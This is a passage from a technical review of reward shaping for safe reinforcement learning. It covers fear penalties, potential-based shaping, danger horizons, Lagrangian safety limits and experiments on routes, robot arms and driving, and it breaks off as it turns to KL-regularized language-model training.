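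The usual remedy is Grześ's rule, which sets the potential of the last state to zero. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that this works even when episodes end at different times and in different states. But *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps the final potential, because setting it to zero gives all episodes from the same start that miss the goal the same shaped return, however close they came. The method gives up exact invariance to learn faster. With a danger potential, keeping the final potential amounts to a small penalty for ending an episode in the danger zone.

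The remedy also depends on how the learner handles the cutoff. At the time limit, some learners add the estimated value of the last state, as if the episode had continued. That estimate already offsets the last state's potential, so the potential should keep its usual value. Setting it to zero would give the agent a bonus of almost 10 for being in the danger zone at the cutoff.

### Different discount factors

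The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the learner. If it uses g while the learner uses γ, it splits into two parts:

gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (g − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is a proper potential difference and cancels. With Φ = −λF, the rest is a fear penalty with a weight of (g − γ)λ. Jeon and colleagues' humanoid runners had an undiscounted shaping term, so g was 1. If such a term used a danger potential with λ = 10 and the learner had γ = 0.99, it would add a fear penalty with a weight of 0.1. By the bound on lost return from intrinsic fear, the agent would then lose at most 0.1 in task return for each danger-zone state that the task-optimal policy visits.

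If g is smaller than γ, the sign changes and the agent earns a bonus for danger. In the undiscounted route example with an event penalty of 30, the short route is worth 9 and the long route 10. If a designer copies the shaping formula with a discount of 0.99, the agent earns 0.01λ for each of the three danger-zone states. When λ exceeds about 33, the short route along the edge becomes optimal again, although the term was intended to warn the agent about the edge.

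Automatically written rewards make such errors more likely. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write reward functions for small grid worlds and robot tasks. They did not require the generated code to include the discount correction, so they do not claim that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also warn that a bonus on every step can make an agent prolong an episode. A penalty on every step in a danger zone can have the opposite effect and give the agent a reason to end the episode early. A one-time bonus does not accumulate, but it can still change which path the agent prefers. So can a one-time penalty for entering the danger zone, if the agent never gets it back.

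### What happens with a short-sighted learner

Even a correct potential produces odd rewards from one step to the next. Suppose the potential is −10 in the danger zone and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.99:

- Entering the zone costs 9.9, because 0.99 × (−10) − 0 = −9.9.
- Each further step inside pays 0.1, because 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1.
- Leaving pays 10.

The 0.1 is like interest on a delayed refund. An agent that leaves now gets 10. If it waits one step, it gets 0.1 plus a refund worth 9.9, which is also 10. A visit of any length therefore adds up to zero, counted from the moment of entry. Wiewiora says potential-based shaping guarantees that no loop through the states brings a net benefit. With discounting and a negative potential, a six-step loop inside the zone yields about 0.6 by itself, but delaying the refund reduces its value by the same amount.

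This balance holds only if the learner plans as far ahead as the discount factor implies. A learner that considers only the next reward will not enter the zone, even when the goal lies just beyond it. Once inside, it treats every step that keeps it there as slightly good. At the edge, it has no preference between leaving safely and falling, since both give a reward of 10, unless the reward includes an event penalty.

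A learner that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 is less extreme. Entering and immediately leaving lowers its discounted return by 9.9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.9, and a longer stay lowers it more. The potential therefore works like a fear penalty with a weight of 0.9, in line with the formula for mismatched discount factors. It makes the learner more cautious than the task reward alone would, but the extra caution disappears if the designer later lengthens the learner's planning horizon.

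Danger estimates that change gradually cause another problem. Müller and Kudenko showed that a continuous potential can give a shaping reward with the wrong sign when it changes little between steps. If Φ is −10F, a move that raises the danger estimate from 0.800 to 0.805 gives a reward of 10 × 0.800 − 9.9 × 0.805 = 0.03. The reward is positive for any relative increase of less than about 1%. A robot that makes dozens of decisions per second could therefore receive a small positive reward at every step as it drifts toward an edge. This misleads a learner that relies on immediate rewards, but doesn't affect one that adds up the rewards over the whole episode.

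### Danger models that change during training

A danger model usually keeps learning along with the agent, so the potential of a state can change between the agent's arrival and its departure. Suppose λ is 10, there is no discounting, and the model rates a state's danger at 0.2 when the agent arrives but at 0.8 by the time the agent leaves. The agent loses 2 on arrival and gains 8 on leaving, a net gain of 6 for visiting a state that the model now rates as dangerous.

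The solution is to use the same rating for both moves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the conditions, which go back to a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko. The potential may change from one step to the next as long as consecutive terms share the same value, so that they cancel. It must also stay bounded in tasks that never end, and in tasks that do end, the final potential must not depend on the last action.

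A deep Q-network with replay trains on single moves from many different episodes, so it never adds up the shaping rewards from one visit to a state. If the buffer stores those rewards, most records of entering a state may come from when the danger model rated it 0.2, and most records of leaving it from when the model rated it 0.8. The learned values then include the same false profit. The designer can avoid this by recomputing both potentials with the current model each time a move is replayed. The network then trains with a single valid potential at any moment, although its existing values still reflect earlier ones. If the designer freezes the danger model before training ends, the ordinary guarantee applies from then on.

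*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* analyzes a potential that equals the agent's current value estimate multiplied by a constant, η, and so changes with every training step. Learning provably converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), and the best actions stay the same. No fixed potential would produce the same sequence of updates. At γ = 0.99 the upper limit is only 0.005, but in tests on 40 Atari games an η of about 2 worked best overall, raising the median score from 45% to 60% of human performance. Changing potentials may therefore work in practice even outside the range where convergence is proven. The result does not transfer directly to danger models, which learn from catastrophes rather than from the agent's value estimates.

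A proof also guarantees less when the danger model changes during training. If the potential depends on the model's training history, the agent's state no longer contains everything that determines its reward. Researchers can formally restore invariance by adding that history to the state. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* stresses that a guarantee for this enlarged problem does not imply that the original environment's optimal policies remain optimal.

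### Danger scores that depend on the action

Many danger models rate actions as well as states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022), for example, trains a classifier to predict the probability that taking an action in a state will lead to an unsafe state, and subtracts λ times this probability from the reward at every step. This is a fear penalty on actions, and the general test applies to it unchanged.

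Using such a score as a potential makes the shaping term γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Over an episode that ends with a potential of zero, these terms add up to −Φ(s₀, a₀). The agent chooses its first action, though not its starting state, so the total can vary between policies.

In the route example, an event penalty of 30 makes the short route worth 9 and the long route worth 10. If the potential is −30 times the risk of a fall, it is −3 for the first move of the short route and 0 for the first move of the long one. The shaping terms then add 3 to the short route, which exactly offsets its expected event penalty and raises its value to 12. An agent that compares these values takes the dangerous short route, the opposite of the intended effect.

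To recover the right choice, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its learned values before comparing actions. The short route then gets its correct score, 12 − 3 = 9.

### Turning any penalty into a potential

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any extra reward into a potential automatically. This seemed to offer the benefits of a fear penalty without changing the optimal policy. Their method trains a second value function, Φ, on the extra reward with its sign reversed, and uses the difference between Φ's successive predictions as the shaping term. They argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent can choose the action with the highest learned value, and the optimal policy stays the same.

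Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake. At any point in training, the shift in the agent's action values depends on the current Φ, not the initial one. Starting Φ at zero therefore helps only at the first step.

For a fear penalty, the consequence is easy to work out. Once Φ has converged, it predicts the total penalty still to come, and it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = λF + γ · E Φ(s′, a′)

Rearranging shows that the shaping term, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), averages −λF, so the converted penalty is the same as the original fear penalty. With λ = 1 and k = 3, the short route has a value of 9 and the long route 10, so the optimal policy changes just as it would have without the conversion.

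Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw using their four-cell grid. With misleading advice, the original method never reached the optimal policy, even with more exploration. The agent did find the optimal policy when it added the current Φ back to its values. But with this correction, it learned more slowly with good advice than with none. This happened because the latest Φ differed from the earlier versions that had shaped the reward, and when the advice was good, the difference discouraged the recommended actions.

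### A repair that depends on the action

Forbes and colleagues' 2025 method, ADOPS, keeps the extra reward but changes it wherever it would reverse a decision. The learner uses two value estimates, one for the task reward and one for the extra reward, to judge whether an action is better or worse than its current policy. If an action is worse for the task but the extra reward would make it look at least as good, the method lowers the extra reward just enough to prevent this. If an action is at least as good for the task but the extra reward would make it look worse, the method raises the extra reward.

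With a fear penalty of λ = 0.5, the short route has a penalized return of 10.5 and still beats the long route, so ADOPS changes nothing for an agent on the short route. With λ = 1, the short route's return drops to 9. ADOPS then subtracts slightly more than 1 from the agent's reward for turning onto the long route, which lowers that route's return to just under 9. This removes exactly the part of the fear penalty that would have made the agent safer. That is right for a designer who trusts the task reward, but it defeats the purpose if the designer wants the penalty to correct that reward.

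The example also shows why the proof needs an extra assumption. While the agent still takes the long route, ADOPS raises the short route only to a tie at 10, so the agent could keep taking the long one. Forbes and colleagues assume that training will not settle on such a policy, because changing one action would be no worse at first and strictly better once the agent had adopted the change. The proof also assumes exact value estimates, which are hardest to obtain early in training.

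In Montezuma's Revenge, all versions of ADOPS had higher final scores than several earlier methods that preserve the optimal policy. The best version introduced the corrections gradually as the value estimates improved, and it was the only one reported as significantly better than the exploration bonus alone (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each).

One of the earlier methods took back all the bonuses at once at the end of each episode, and its agent never scored a point. To cancel a bonus of 1 from the first step, the agent must lose 1/γᴺ⁻¹ on the last of N steps, which is about 23,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99. Refunding fear penalties at the end of a long episode would cause the same problem with the opposite sign, and the agent would get the enormous refund even if the episode ended in a fall. None of these experiments tested a danger penalty, so it is unknown how well ADOPS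 handles one.

### Two shaping methods for safety rules

An appendix to *RECREG*, from October 2026, compares two shaping methods in a task with explicit safety rules. The agent moves around a 15-by-15 grid and earns a reward of 1 for each colored goal it enters. Each move has a one-in-ten chance of going in a random direction. A small automaton (a list of stages with conditions for moving between them) tracks how close the agent is to breaking a rule about what it must do after stepping on a bomb.

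Both methods assign a number to each stage and add the discounted change in this number to the agent's safety cost. The potential-based version calculates the numbers by planning through the automaton, so stages closer to a violation have higher costs. The cycle-based version counts the steps needed to get back to the automaton's initial stage, which rewards the agent for returning to safety quickly. It gives the violation an infinite value.

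The researchers tried both versions with two learners. One has a separate safe policy that takes over when the proposed action is too risky. The other is ordinary Q-learning with a fixed weight on the safety cost.

| Learner | Potential-based shaping | Cycle-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safe policy | Slightly unstable, settled on a suboptimal policy | More stable, reached the optimum |
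| Q-learning with a weighted cost | Collapsed to the safest policy, with no reward | Improved both safety and reward |

The cycle-based version did better with both learners, but its infinite value breaks the rules for a potential, which must be bounded and return to zero at the end. Taken literally, it adds an unlimited event penalty for violations, and that penalty, rather than a more useful measure of the distance to safety, may explain the better results. Q-learning collapsed with potential-based shaping, which shows that a learner can still miss the optimum when the added term is designed to preserve it. The researchers attribute the collapse to the difficulty of balancing reward against a weighted safety cost.

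The only evidence is learning curves for one environment. It is also unclear which rule the agent had to follow. The appendix lists a rule that requires the agent to stay on a bomb for one more step, but gives its automaton 22 stages in one place and 4 in another. The figure of 22 matches a harder rule, which requires the agent to reach a medical station within 10 steps.

### The missing direct comparison

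The RECREG experiment compares two kinds of shaping, not a fear penalty with a potential. A literature search found no experiment that trains one agent with a fear penalty and another with a potential built from the same danger model. Jeon and colleagues came close with their humanoid, but they used measures of posture instead of a danger model. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a danger potential in their lava grid without a matching penalty.

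The route example suggests that such an experiment should compare the agents' routes before and after the danger term is removed. Both agents would need the same frozen danger model and the same event penalty, in an environment small enough to calculate the optimal policies exactly. After training, the researchers would remove the danger term and let both agents continue learning. If the fear penalty had changed the optimum, the penalized agent should gradually return to the riskier route, while the agent with the potential should already be on it. If both agents had been equally safe before the removal and both then relapsed, the danger term had mainly been preventing forgetting.

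## How penalty weight and fear horizon trade off

A designer who adds a fear penalty must choose its weight λ and the fear horizon k. Raising either increases the total penalty on a risky route, so a larger value of one can partly make up for a smaller value of the other. But a wide horizon can also penalize the safe route, and then no weight will make the agent choose that route.

### The route example at five horizons

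The short route has a task return of 12 and passes through one state at each distance from 5 steps to 1 step from the edge. The long route has a task return of 10 and passes through one state 5 steps from the edge and eight states 4 steps from it. With the clean danger estimate, each route loses λ for every visit to the zone, and declining the task always returns 0.

| Fear horizon (k) | Zone visits, short route | Zone visits, long route | What changes as the weight rises |
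|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Long route above 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Long route above 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Long route above 2/3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Agent declines above 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | Agent declines above 2.4 |

(The formal definition in the paper by Lipton and colleagues counts only states fewer than k steps away, so in their numbering these horizons are 2 to 6.)

At the first three horizons, the long route stays outside the danger zone. The agent gives up 2 in task return by taking it but avoids k zone visits, so it switches to the long route when λ × k exceeds 2. A wider horizon raises k, so a smaller weight is enough to make the agent switch.

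At k = 4 the zone covers most of the long route. That route is now worth 10 − 8λ and the short one 12 − 4λ, so the long route is worse at every weight λ. The agent keeps taking the short route, and falling one time in ten, until λ exceeds 3 and it stops traveling.

Widening the fear horizon by one step can reverse the optimal policy. With a weight of 1 and a horizon of 3, the agent takes the long route. If the designer then widens the horizon to 4 as an extra precaution, the agent goes back to the edge. The wider zone can also undo a penalty that was working. An event penalty of 30 makes the long route optimal by 10 to 9 without any fear penalty, but adding a fear penalty with k = 4 makes the short route optimal again once λ exceeds 0.25.

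This happens because the clean estimate is the same 4 steps from the edge as 1 step from it. Suppose the danger estimate instead shrinks with distance as F = ((6 − d)/6)², where d is the number of steps to the edge. Hao used a penalty of this shape on a robot arm. The zone now covers both routes, but the danger estimates add up to 1.53 on the short route and 0.92 on the long one, so the long route is optimal for weights between 3.3 and 10.9. Without the square, F = (6 − d)/6, the totals are 2.50 and 2.83, and the long route is never optimal.

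Another way to avoid the problem is to use a danger estimate that depends on what the agent will do next. With a risk discount of 0.9, the safety critic described at the start produces estimates that add up to 0.47 over the six moves of the short route and are 0 for every move of the long route. Penalizing those estimates makes the long route optimal at any weight above 4.3.

### Each policy as a straight line

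A policy with task return J and N zone visits has a penalized return of J − λN, where λ is the penalty weight. Plotted against λ, this is a straight line that starts at J and has slope −N. The optimal policy at a given weight is the one whose line is highest there. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the upper envelope of these lines as a convex curve made of straight pieces.

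With k = 3, the envelope follows the short route's line, 12 − 3λ, until that line falls to 10, and then follows the long route's flat line. With k = 4, the long route's line starts below the short route's and falls faster, so it never reaches the envelope.

As the weight rises, the zone visits and the task return of the optimal policy can only fall or stay the same. To see why, let policy 1 be optimal at the weight λ₁ and policy 2 at a larger weight λ₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

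J₁ − λ₁N₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁N₂

J₂ − λ₂N₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂N₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the task returns and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(N₁ − N₂) ≥ 0, so N₂ ≤ N₁. The first inequality then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ λ₁(N₁ − N₂) ≥ 0.

This guarantee covers zone visits but not catastrophes. Suppose the long route is closed, k is 3, and the agent can also leap across a corner. The leap takes 6 moves and passes through only one danger-zone state, but it has a 30% chance of ending in a fall, so its task return is 0.7 × 20 − 6 = 8. The agent takes the short route at weights below 2, leaps at weights between 2 and 8, and declines above that. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 therefore cuts zone visits from three to one but triples the chance of a fall. A fear penalty can give an agent a reason to hurry through danger even when hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely.

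Some reasonable policies are not optimal at any penalty weight. Suppose that k = 3, both original routes are open, and a middle route has a task return of 10.5 and one zone visit. No other route is at least as good on both task return and zone visits. But at a weight of 2/3, where the short and long routes are both worth 10, the middle route is worth only 9.83, and at every other weight it trails one of them by more. If its task return were 11, it would be optimal for weights between 0.5 and 1.

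*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term "convex hull" for the set of policies that are each best under some weighting. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can miss some of the best compromises when the agent must commit to a single option, using a simple choice among fixed options. It recommends Tchebycheff scalarization, which picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest. In the example, the ideal is a task return of 12 with no zone visits. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 3 for the short route, 2 for the long one and 1.5 for the middle one, so the rule picks the middle route. The drawback is that a designer cannot get the same result by adding a term to the reward at each step, because the largest shortfall is not a sum of rewards.

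### A limit on danger and its price

Few designers know what one visit to a dangerous state is worth in units of reward. It may be easier to say how many visits are acceptable and let training find the weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard method. For a limit of d zone visits per episode, the agent maximizes

J − λ(N − d)

and after each round of training the weight changes to

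λ ← max(0, λ + η(N − d))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

The weight at which this process settles equals the task return the agent would gain if the designer allowed one more visit. In the route example with k = 3 and a limit of 1.5, the best policy takes each route half the time and has a task return of 11. Allowing one more visit would let the agent take the short route more often and gain 2/3, so the weight is 2/3. The weight is the same for every limit between 0 and 3, although the best policy differs. Above 3, the limit no longer restricts the agent and the weight is zero.

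Limiting visits to the danger zone does not fix a badly drawn zone. With k = 4 and a limit of 2 visits on average, the agent does best by taking the short route half the time and declining otherwise, for a task return of 6. The equivalent penalty is then 3 per visit, and the agent still never takes the long route, which involves eight visits.

The update rule can also fail to settle. Suppose k is 3, the limit is 1.5, the step size is 0.1, and the agent finds the best route for the current weight before each update. Starting from zero, the weight rises by 0.15 per update until it reaches 0.75. The agent then switches to the long route, the weight drops to 0.60, the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats. On average the agent meets the limit exactly, but half the time it makes three zone visits per episode.

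*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses control theory to explain such swings. The rule adds up past violations, so the weight lags a quarter of a cycle behind them. The paper's remedy is to make the weight also respond to the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even this version oscillates and often breaks the limit during training. Its own controller, which treats unexpected changes as disturbances to cancel, reduced violations by up to 74%.

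Another option is to penalize only danger above the limit. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty of this kind. Any weight at least as large as the limit's Lagrange multiplier then gives the same optimum as the limit itself. In the example with k = 3, the penalty applies only to average visits above 1.5. Every weight above 2/3, even 1,000, makes the half-and-half policy optimal, whereas an ordinary fear penalty with those weights selects the long route. The designer therefore needs only a number safely above the multiplier, not its exact value. In the paper's experiments, a weight of 5 worked across six tasks.

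That method limits the discounted number of future violations, so the limit also sets a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.1 rules out any action certain to cause a violation within about 229 steps, while a limit of 0.5 rules out such actions only within about 68 steps. A needlessly long horizon does little harm here, because the method estimates violations under the agent's own policy instead of marking everything near an obstacle as dangerous. If a racing car can still avoid an obstacle 20 steps away, planning further ahead does not change the best way to drive.

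### SAGE and its fear budget

SAGE, the driving method in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, limits average fear to a budget set by the designer. Its fear signal is a weighted average of the predicted probability of a safety violation and the uncertainty of the model that makes the prediction. The penalty weight rises when average fear is above the budget and falls when it is below, so nobody has to tune a fixed penalty by hand.

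Including uncertainty means the budget also restricts unfamiliar driving. An unknown but harmless road can raise the weight and make the car more cautious until the model learns the road. When the researchers moved the car to a new route after 1,000 episodes, average fear rose immediately and then declined as the car adapted.

SAGE also hands control to an expert when fear exceeds a separate threshold. The agent later imitates the expert's actions, especially those it estimates are much better than its own. The threshold drops when the model's recent predictions have been poor, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations.

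SAGE's driving tests used recorded Waymo traffic, with other vehicles' behavior altered to create dangerous encounters. On 100 scenarios that the agents had not trained on, SAGE collided in 13.2%, compared with 29.0% for an earlier fear-based method and 43.8% for SAC, a standard learner. Its average speed was only slightly lower than theirs. A small wheeled robot trained with SAGE also reached its goal in all 80 indoor trials, while the next best method succeeded in 70. These results are strong for the whole system, but the expert's help could account for much of the difference, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the fear budget itself.

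A larger fear weight also requires a larger event penalty in SAGE. The event penalty is meant to make every unsafe drive worth less than any safe one, and a safe drive can still incur a fear penalty. The derivation of the event penalty subtracts the fear penalty once per drive, but the learning target subtracts it at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the part of the event penalty that depends on the fear weight should therefore be about 100 times larger than the derivation gives to support the guarantee.

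### A minimum weight for a predicted risk

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022), Zhang and Guo derive in advance a weight for the risk penalty that should be large enough. They consider a path of H steps that ends in failure and assume that the risk rises linearly from p₀ at the start to 1 at the end. The risk passes a chosen threshold η after T steps, where T is (η − p₀)/(1 − p₀) × H, rounded down.

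The proof compares the best possible failing path with the worst possible safe path of the same length:

1. The failing path earns at most r_max at every step. It pays at least λη at each step after the first T, and the proof ignores whatever it pays before then.
2. The safe path earns at least r_min at every step and pays nothing.
3. The safe path is therefore better if

λ > (r_max − r_min)(1 − γᴴ) / [ηγᵀ(1 − γᴴ⁻ᵀ)]

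With γ = 0.99, a failing path of 100 steps, no initial risk and a reward range of 1, the minimum weights are as follows:

| Risk threshold (η) | Steps of warning before failure | Minimum weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18.2 |

The threshold η acts like a fear horizon. Lowering it gives more steps of warning before the end but reduces the penalty guaranteed at each one. Without discounting, the bound is close to 1/[η(1 − η)], which is smallest at η = 1/2.

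Much of this pattern comes from the proof, which counts only the steps beyond the threshold, and not from the penalty. The penalty is λ times the predicted risk at every step, wherever the threshold lies. If the risk rises linearly, summing these penalties exactly shows that a weight of about 2.4 is enough in all three cases. The threshold has a separate effect in the algorithm, which stops an episode when the predicted risk of the next step exceeds it. Once the risk model is accurate, the agent therefore rarely experiences the steps that the proof counts.

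The second step of the proof is a more serious weakness, because real risk models also assign some risk to safe paths. At a threshold of 0.5, the required weight rises from 5.3 to 11.3 if every step of the safe path has a predicted risk of 0.1. Once that risk reaches about 0.19, no weight satisfies the condition. At a threshold of 0.9, this happens at a risk of 0.055. The same failure occurs in the route example, where no weight makes the long route optimal after the danger zone has spread to cover it.

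The algorithm raises its weight whenever a new failure implies a higher bound. It takes H to be the length of the whole episode, so it treats a robot that runs well for 990 steps and then trips as if it had been heading for a fall from the start. With the threshold of 0.9 used in the experiments, this rule could produce very large weights. For a reward range of 1 and no initial risk, the required weight is 18 for a fall after 100 steps and about 14,900 for a fall after 1,000. The bound grows exponentially with H, like the event penalties that must outweigh a long delay. Even so, on four simulated robots, with three runs of each method, the algorithm performed about as well as that of Thomas and colleagues and far better than two others.

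Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, later replaced the subtracted penalty with a factor that multiplies the reward. The factor depends on the violations so far plus those the agent expects. In their example, with a limit of 25 violations, it is 0.996 at 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. The reward therefore stays almost intact until the total approaches the limit, and turns sharply negative past it. The designer chooses how steeply the factor falls instead of choosing a penalty weight. The method needs positive task rewards, because a negative factor turns a negative reward into a bonus. In the route example, where each move earns a reward of −1, an agent over its limit would gain reward by walking in circles.

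### Warnings that come too late

A fear horizon can also be too short, which helps explain Lipton and colleagues' uneven early results in Cart-Pole. On the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning for exactly the last 5 moves before each failure, when it was too late to save the pole. On the better runs, it often gave intermediate estimates of 0.1 to 0.5, which may have helped the agent distinguish mild danger from certain failure.

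They concluded that intrinsic fear does not seem to help when the danger estimate is above zero only in states from which catastrophe is inevitable. Even such a late penalty would work for a perfect learner, because it lowers the value of the move that made catastrophe inevitable. But a real learner has to carry the penalty back to that move through many updates, the same difficulty it has with an ordinary event penalty. The Cart-Pole result therefore concerns how well the agent learns, whereas the horizon in the route example changes which policy is optimal.

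The longer horizon of 20 worked better and, surprisingly, did not cause the opposite problem. Untrained agents drop the pole in fewer than 20 steps, so even the starting position is formally in the danger zone. The method still worked because the fear model's labels come from the agent's own paths. Once the agent can balance the pole for a long time, most upright positions end up in the safe buffer and their danger estimates fall. If a designer instead marked every state within 20 steps of a possible failure as dangerous, a skilled agent would receive the same penalty at every step. With a penalty weight above the reward of 1 per step, dropping the pole quickly would then become optimal.

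### A robot arm among hidden obstacles

Hao measured the effects of penalty weight and fear horizon on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal behind two pillars. The arm could not sense the pillars, but it could learn their usual positions from experience because they stood in roughly the same places in every episode. Their positions varied by up to 15 mm either way. The pillars' radius was always 30 mm in training and went up to 55 mm in the tests.

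The reward penalized the arm by 0.05 for every step and by a further 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, which the arm could pass through. Hao added a proximity penalty that started 80 mm from a pillar's surface and grew with the square of the arm's progress toward it, reaching 1.5 per step at the surface. This is a fear penalty with a hand-written danger estimate, and its horizon is the 80 mm margin, measured as a distance.

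With the proximity penalty, the arm kept at least 47.9 mm from the pillars on average, compared with 9.6 mm without it. Its path was about 19% longer, at 0.57 m instead of 0.48 m. Hao also tried to get the same distance by raising the collision penalty 25 and 50 times. In the table, a safe success is a trip that reaches the goal without a collision:

| Reward | Closest distance (mm) | Safe successes, 30 mm pillars | Safe successes, 55 mm pillars |
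|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 and proximity penalty | 47.9 | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The line picture explains why the larger collision penalties did so little. A path that just misses a pillar and one that stays far from it both have zero collisions, so their lines have the same slope and the shorter path is better at every penalty weight. A heavier penalty gives the arm a reason to stay clear of the pillars' drift, but no reason to keep any farther away. At a penalty of 10, collisions with the pillars used in training did fall from 6.5% to 1.0% of trips. The same argument applies to a limit on collisions, which an arm can satisfy with almost no distance to spare.

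At 55 mm, the arm stayed safe without adapting to the larger pillars. It could not sense them and followed the same paths as before, but its usual distance of 47.9 mm was greater than the 25 mm by which the pillars had grown. The arm trained without the proximity penalty had only 9.6 mm to spare.

The arm's safer path has a closest distance of 47.9 mm, well inside the 80 mm margin, so it still passes through the danger zone, as the long route does at k = 4. The arm takes this path because the penalty falls steeply with distance. If the penalty were flat across the margin, moving from 10 mm to 48 mm away would not reduce it.

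In a further test, Hao changed the margin and the weight one at a time, with 10 training runs for each setting:

| Margin (mm) | Weight | Closest distance (mm) | Path (m) | Safe successes, 30 mm pillars | Safe successes, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 | 25.3 | 0.522 | 91.6% | 53.2% |
| 60 | 1.5 | 36.8 | 0.528 | 93.2% | 81.8% |
| 80 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 0.581 | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 56.5 | 0.600 | 92.0% | 84.2% |
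| 80 | 0.75 | 25.0 | 0.515 | 91.0% | 51.8% |
| 80 | 3.0 | 67.8 | 0.764 | 55.6% | 54.4% |

In this range, halving the margin had almost the same effect on distance, path length and safety as halving the weight. Doubling the weight nearly eliminated collisions, but 3 of the 10 runs never learned to reach the goal. The heavier penalty probably kept the arms in those runs from finding the way around the danger. Staying still was probably not the optimal policy, because an arm that doesn't move is penalized for all 100 steps, both for the step itself and for its distance from the goal.

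Even at the standard weight, the proximity penalty lengthened the arm's path and also made it miss more goals at the far edge of the goal area. It reached 84% of those goals and 98% of the others, while arms without the penalty reached 99% of both. But the arm with the penalty learned to avoid the pillars much sooner. Half of the runs with the penalty had their last collision by 15,000 training steps, compared with about 127,500 steps for half of the runs without it.

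The gap probably looks larger than it would on a real arm because Hao let the arm pass through pillars for a small penalty. In early trials, the first collision ended the episode, and the arms without the proximity penalty collided every time. With the change, an arm loses little by cutting through a pillar, especially if it would otherwise need a long detour.

### Changing the threshold for fear

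Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues varied the size of the danger zone in another way. They gave a neural network 38 short image sequences of an agent walking into a deadly state and 38 of an agent moving elsewhere. A new agent then lost reward whenever the resemblance between its last few steps and the deadly sequences passed a threshold. A low threshold makes many situations frightening, as a wide fear horizon does.

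The agents had to find a goal in a simulated street scene within 150 steps. Death ended the episode without a penalty, so longer episodes mostly meant that the agent had stayed alive. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, along with the highest goal reward in each condition:

| Fear signal | Average episode length | Highest goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.057 |
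| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.026 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.082 |
| Older method, afraid at every step | 61 | 0.028 |
| No fear | 115 | 0 |

The agents with a high threshold found the goal most often but died sooner, which fits the expected trade-off between safety and task return. The evidence is weak because episode length did not differ clearly between the low and middle thresholds, and hardly any agents learned the task. They learned to stay alive longer, but average goal rewards were 0.001 or less in every condition, compared with 0.77 for a method that starts from a known good policy.

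The older method compared single images instead of sequences and gave the agent a small penalty at every step, as if the danger zone covered the whole street. Moving somewhere safer did not remove the penalty, so the agent could escape it only by ending the episode. In the route example, an agent in that position declines the task. Here the quickest way to end the episode was to die, and episodes became about half as long as they were without fear.

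## What changes when the agent is a language model

A language model can be a reinforcement learning agent. Its state is the text so far, including the prompt and any output from tools such as search engines. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. An episode is one attempt, from the prompt to the end of the answer. The danger zone might consist of states in which the agent is sending an unsafe search query or has write access to a production database.

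Designers can subtract a fear penalty from the reward as before, but two common features of language-model training change its effect. One is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually one that already follows instructions. With drift strength β, training maximizes

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where R(y) is the total reward of attempt y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's attempts. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the drift penalty keeps the model where its language is still good and the learned reward is still reliable.

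The other feature is group comparison, as in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same prompt. To get each attempt's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token of an above-average attempt more likely and every token of a below-average attempt less likely.

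### The optimum under a drift penalty

Suppose that the environment is deterministic, so the model's choices alone determine the probability of each attempt. Define a new policy by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for R(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

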